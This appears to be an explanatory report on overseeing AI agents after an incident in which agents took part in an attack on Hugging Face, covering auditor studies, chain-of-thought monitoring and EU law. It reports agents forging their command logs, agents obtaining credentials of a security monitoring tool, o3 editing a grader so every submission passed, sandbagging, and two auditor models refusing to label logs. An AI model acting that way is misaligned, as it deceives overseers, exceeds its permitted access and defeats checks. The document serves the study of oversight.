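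Deliberate deception would have been harder to notice. Instances of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had. Readers on LessWrong asked whether OpenAI would have allowed a model from another company.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work could not have been done by hand in the time they had. Greenblatt notes that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying and still had trouble explaining what had happened. He thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is improving at explaining them, though nobody has measured either trend.

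### Records that agents can change

About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had falsified. The agents had learned to replace part of the software that ran their commands, so that the log showed one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the log showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small experiments like this one. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but a skilful forgery might be undetectable.

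The setup for each forgery was still visible in the transcript, which gave the investigators something to search for. A second record that the agent cannot alter, such as a network log, would be a better safeguard because a false command would not match it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a post on a company's blog, argues for moving the whole record out of the agent's reach. This is hard to do. According to OpenAI's technical report, as recounted in the same post, agents later obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

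People can also limit what investigators see. OpenAI set the period and the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues could cover, supplied the model time free of charge, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, which they stand by. Some commenters on LessWrong replied that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill for future access cannot be independent. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let outsiders conduct, or at least review, the most serious investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

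### A test of AI auditors

The investigators could not measure how much their analysis agents had missed, because nobody had a correct account to compare with. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used logs that people had already labelled, taken from METR's MALT collection of logs of frontier models working on programming and research tasks. METR had published a first test of AI auditors on this collection in October 2025. Hall and Thompson repeated that test with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs.

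The auditors looked for reward hacking and for sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. In one case of reward hacking, which every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a contest. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission passed.

When Hall and Thompson set the auditors to raise a false alarm on 5% of innocent logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The usefulness of those rates depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. The auditor flags 80 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 innocent logs. Only about one flag in seven is correct, and the auditor misses 20 cases. A more sensitive setting would catch more of those 20 but also raise more false alarms.

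Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate is possible because false alarms can be subtracted. If the auditor catches a share s of bad logs and wrongly flags a share f of innocent ones, then

share of bad logs = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

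In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of all logs, so the formula gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%, which is correct. But if the true false-alarm rate were 4% and people still assumed 5%, the formula would give a negative number. The method therefore works better for common misbehaviour than for rare sabotage.

These results concern one auditor reading one agent's log, so they do not show whether an auditor can recognise coordination spread over many logs. The agents in the collection date from 2025 or earlier, which gave the newer auditors an advantage they would not have over the strongest current agents. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told models to sabotage their tasks and then edited those instructions out of the models' reasoning. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether an auditor judges models from its own company more leniently.

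### Evidence that may weaken

Most current auditing relies on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) calls a model monitorable to the extent that an observer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. In its tests, monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

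Some of those tests paired one weak monitor with one strong agent. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that the monitor did better with more computing time, and that the extra time helped more if the monitor could also read the agent's reasoning. It also helped to ask the agent follow-up questions and show the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies. An organisation can also make the agent easier to monitor by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which can match the larger model's ability but costs more to run. In a group, this would give weaker members a better chance of following the strongest one's work.

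These advantages may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, warned that developers could lose this source of evidence through how they choose to build models. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the AISI report *Loss of Oversight* and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. The table summarises the main kinds of evidence.

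| Evidence | What it offers now | Weakness or threat |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The most informative sign of trouble | Future models may do less of their reasoning in readable text |
| Actions alone | A minimum level of oversight where harmful acts are obvious | Harmful acts can look ordinary |
| Tests before release | Evidence about abilities and tendencies | Models may recognise a test and behave differently |
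| Stored memories and messages in text | People can read what agents keep and tell each other | Agents may store memories as numbers, or keep learning after release |
| The model's internal workings | Simple methods already monitor some products | More advanced methods are not ready for critical uses |

A change in how agents store memories and exchange messages would damage shared records the most, because people could be unable to understand the messages even if they kept them all. Taylor and colleagues do not treat any single change as certain. Their experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text will become dominant, and about whether training models to be more forthcoming will still work once the models are in use. The overall prediction is that oversight will weaken before AI research becomes fully automated unless developers intervene. UK AISI has been working on tools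 for the evidence that already exists. It says one of them, Transect, helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### Oversight in name only

Better evidence does not help a person who lacks the time or authority to use it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that human oversight of agents is often nominal. Users may have an approval prompt or a pause button but be unable to tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. The report calls these users "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

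Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where an agent could appear to complete a task but closer review would show that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. They say that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, the ability to see what it does, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. More reliable agents can make oversight harder, since people stop paying attention when failures are rare. Groups of agents can also fail to communicate properly, for instance when one agent passes on incomplete information. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight. They also call for a right to audit records after an incident, and say that nobody should be made an overseer without the necessary training, time and authority.

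One objection is that nobody can pay for this much oversight everywhere. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. Recording every step would cost too much, and the data is spread among companies that do not share it. Someone who can judge whether a decision was defensible still has to review the automatic alerts. In computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% of staff in monitoring centres report burnout.

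Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents closely and the rest lightly. Anthropic did something similar with the filters that check its models' output. It ran a check that needs little computation on everything and a more demanding one only on what the first flagged, which reduced the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. Srikumar and Nguyen also want a shared record format, with privacy rules, so that monitoring can work across companies.

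Both measures need adjusting for groups. An agent's risk depends on which other agents act on its output. One that only summarises meetings may still pass a false approval to the agent that pays invoices. Sampling individual messages also breaks up conversations. If a company keeps a random 10% of messages, it has both a question and its answer only 1% of the time. Keeping every message from a random 10% of jobs stores about as many messages and preserves the whole exchange for those jobs.

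Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions on agents only work against failures that somebody has predicted, in answer to people who say companies should restrict agents instead of watching them. The attack on Hugging Face supports their argument, since the agents communicated through a package store that OpenAI had given them for another purpose.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, avoid trusting its output too readily, interpret that output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. Article 26 requires the organisation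 that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to what Passi and Singh ask for.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The payroll repository would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

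Article 14 fits a single system with a single output much better than a group. Suppose one agent collects job applications, a second scores them and a third writes rejections, and each comes from a different company. Each provider can explain its own agent's limits, but an unfair pattern might arise only when the agents work together. Stopping the scoring agent does not recall the scores it has already sent, and an overseer who can override the final rejection may never see the mistake that caused it.

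Article 14 requires oversight by people, so an organisation cannot comply merely by having agents check one another. The agents' reports can help the human overseer, who must also avoid trusting them too readily. The article sets no general minimum for how many people must watch or how many errors they must catch. For remote biometric identification, however, two people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

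### When the auditor is more capable than the reader

Even if the strong agent and the AI auditing it both understand the tax module better than anyone at the company, people can still check several things that do not require understanding it.

People who read the record can check whether it is complete by choosing messages at random and asking the auditor to show where each came from, as Wijk and colleagues did. Confirming a message's source takes far less skill than finding it. Readers can also compare the agents' logs with records that the agents do not control, such as the bank's list of payments. Finally, they can require the auditor to cite an exact entry for every accusation and then read that entry themselves, which exposes invented accusations but not omissions.

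To test for omissions, the company can plant known cases of misbehaviour among the real logs and count how many the auditor reports. If the auditor reports all 20 of 20 planted cases, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of cases like those. This result is weak evidence about subtler sabotage that nobody at the company could have invented, and an auditor that recognises the planted cases can report only those. Several auditors from different companies are less likely to coordinate in hiding something, though they may all overlook the same thing.

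People cannot verify in this way that the tax module is free of hidden faults, or that an auditor that reported nothing was honest, but they can still decide what happens while they are unsure. The company could run the new module alongside the old one, pay employees from the old one, and have someone investigate every payslip on which the two differ. It could then refuse any change whose effects nobody can explain, though this would mean losing some good changes.
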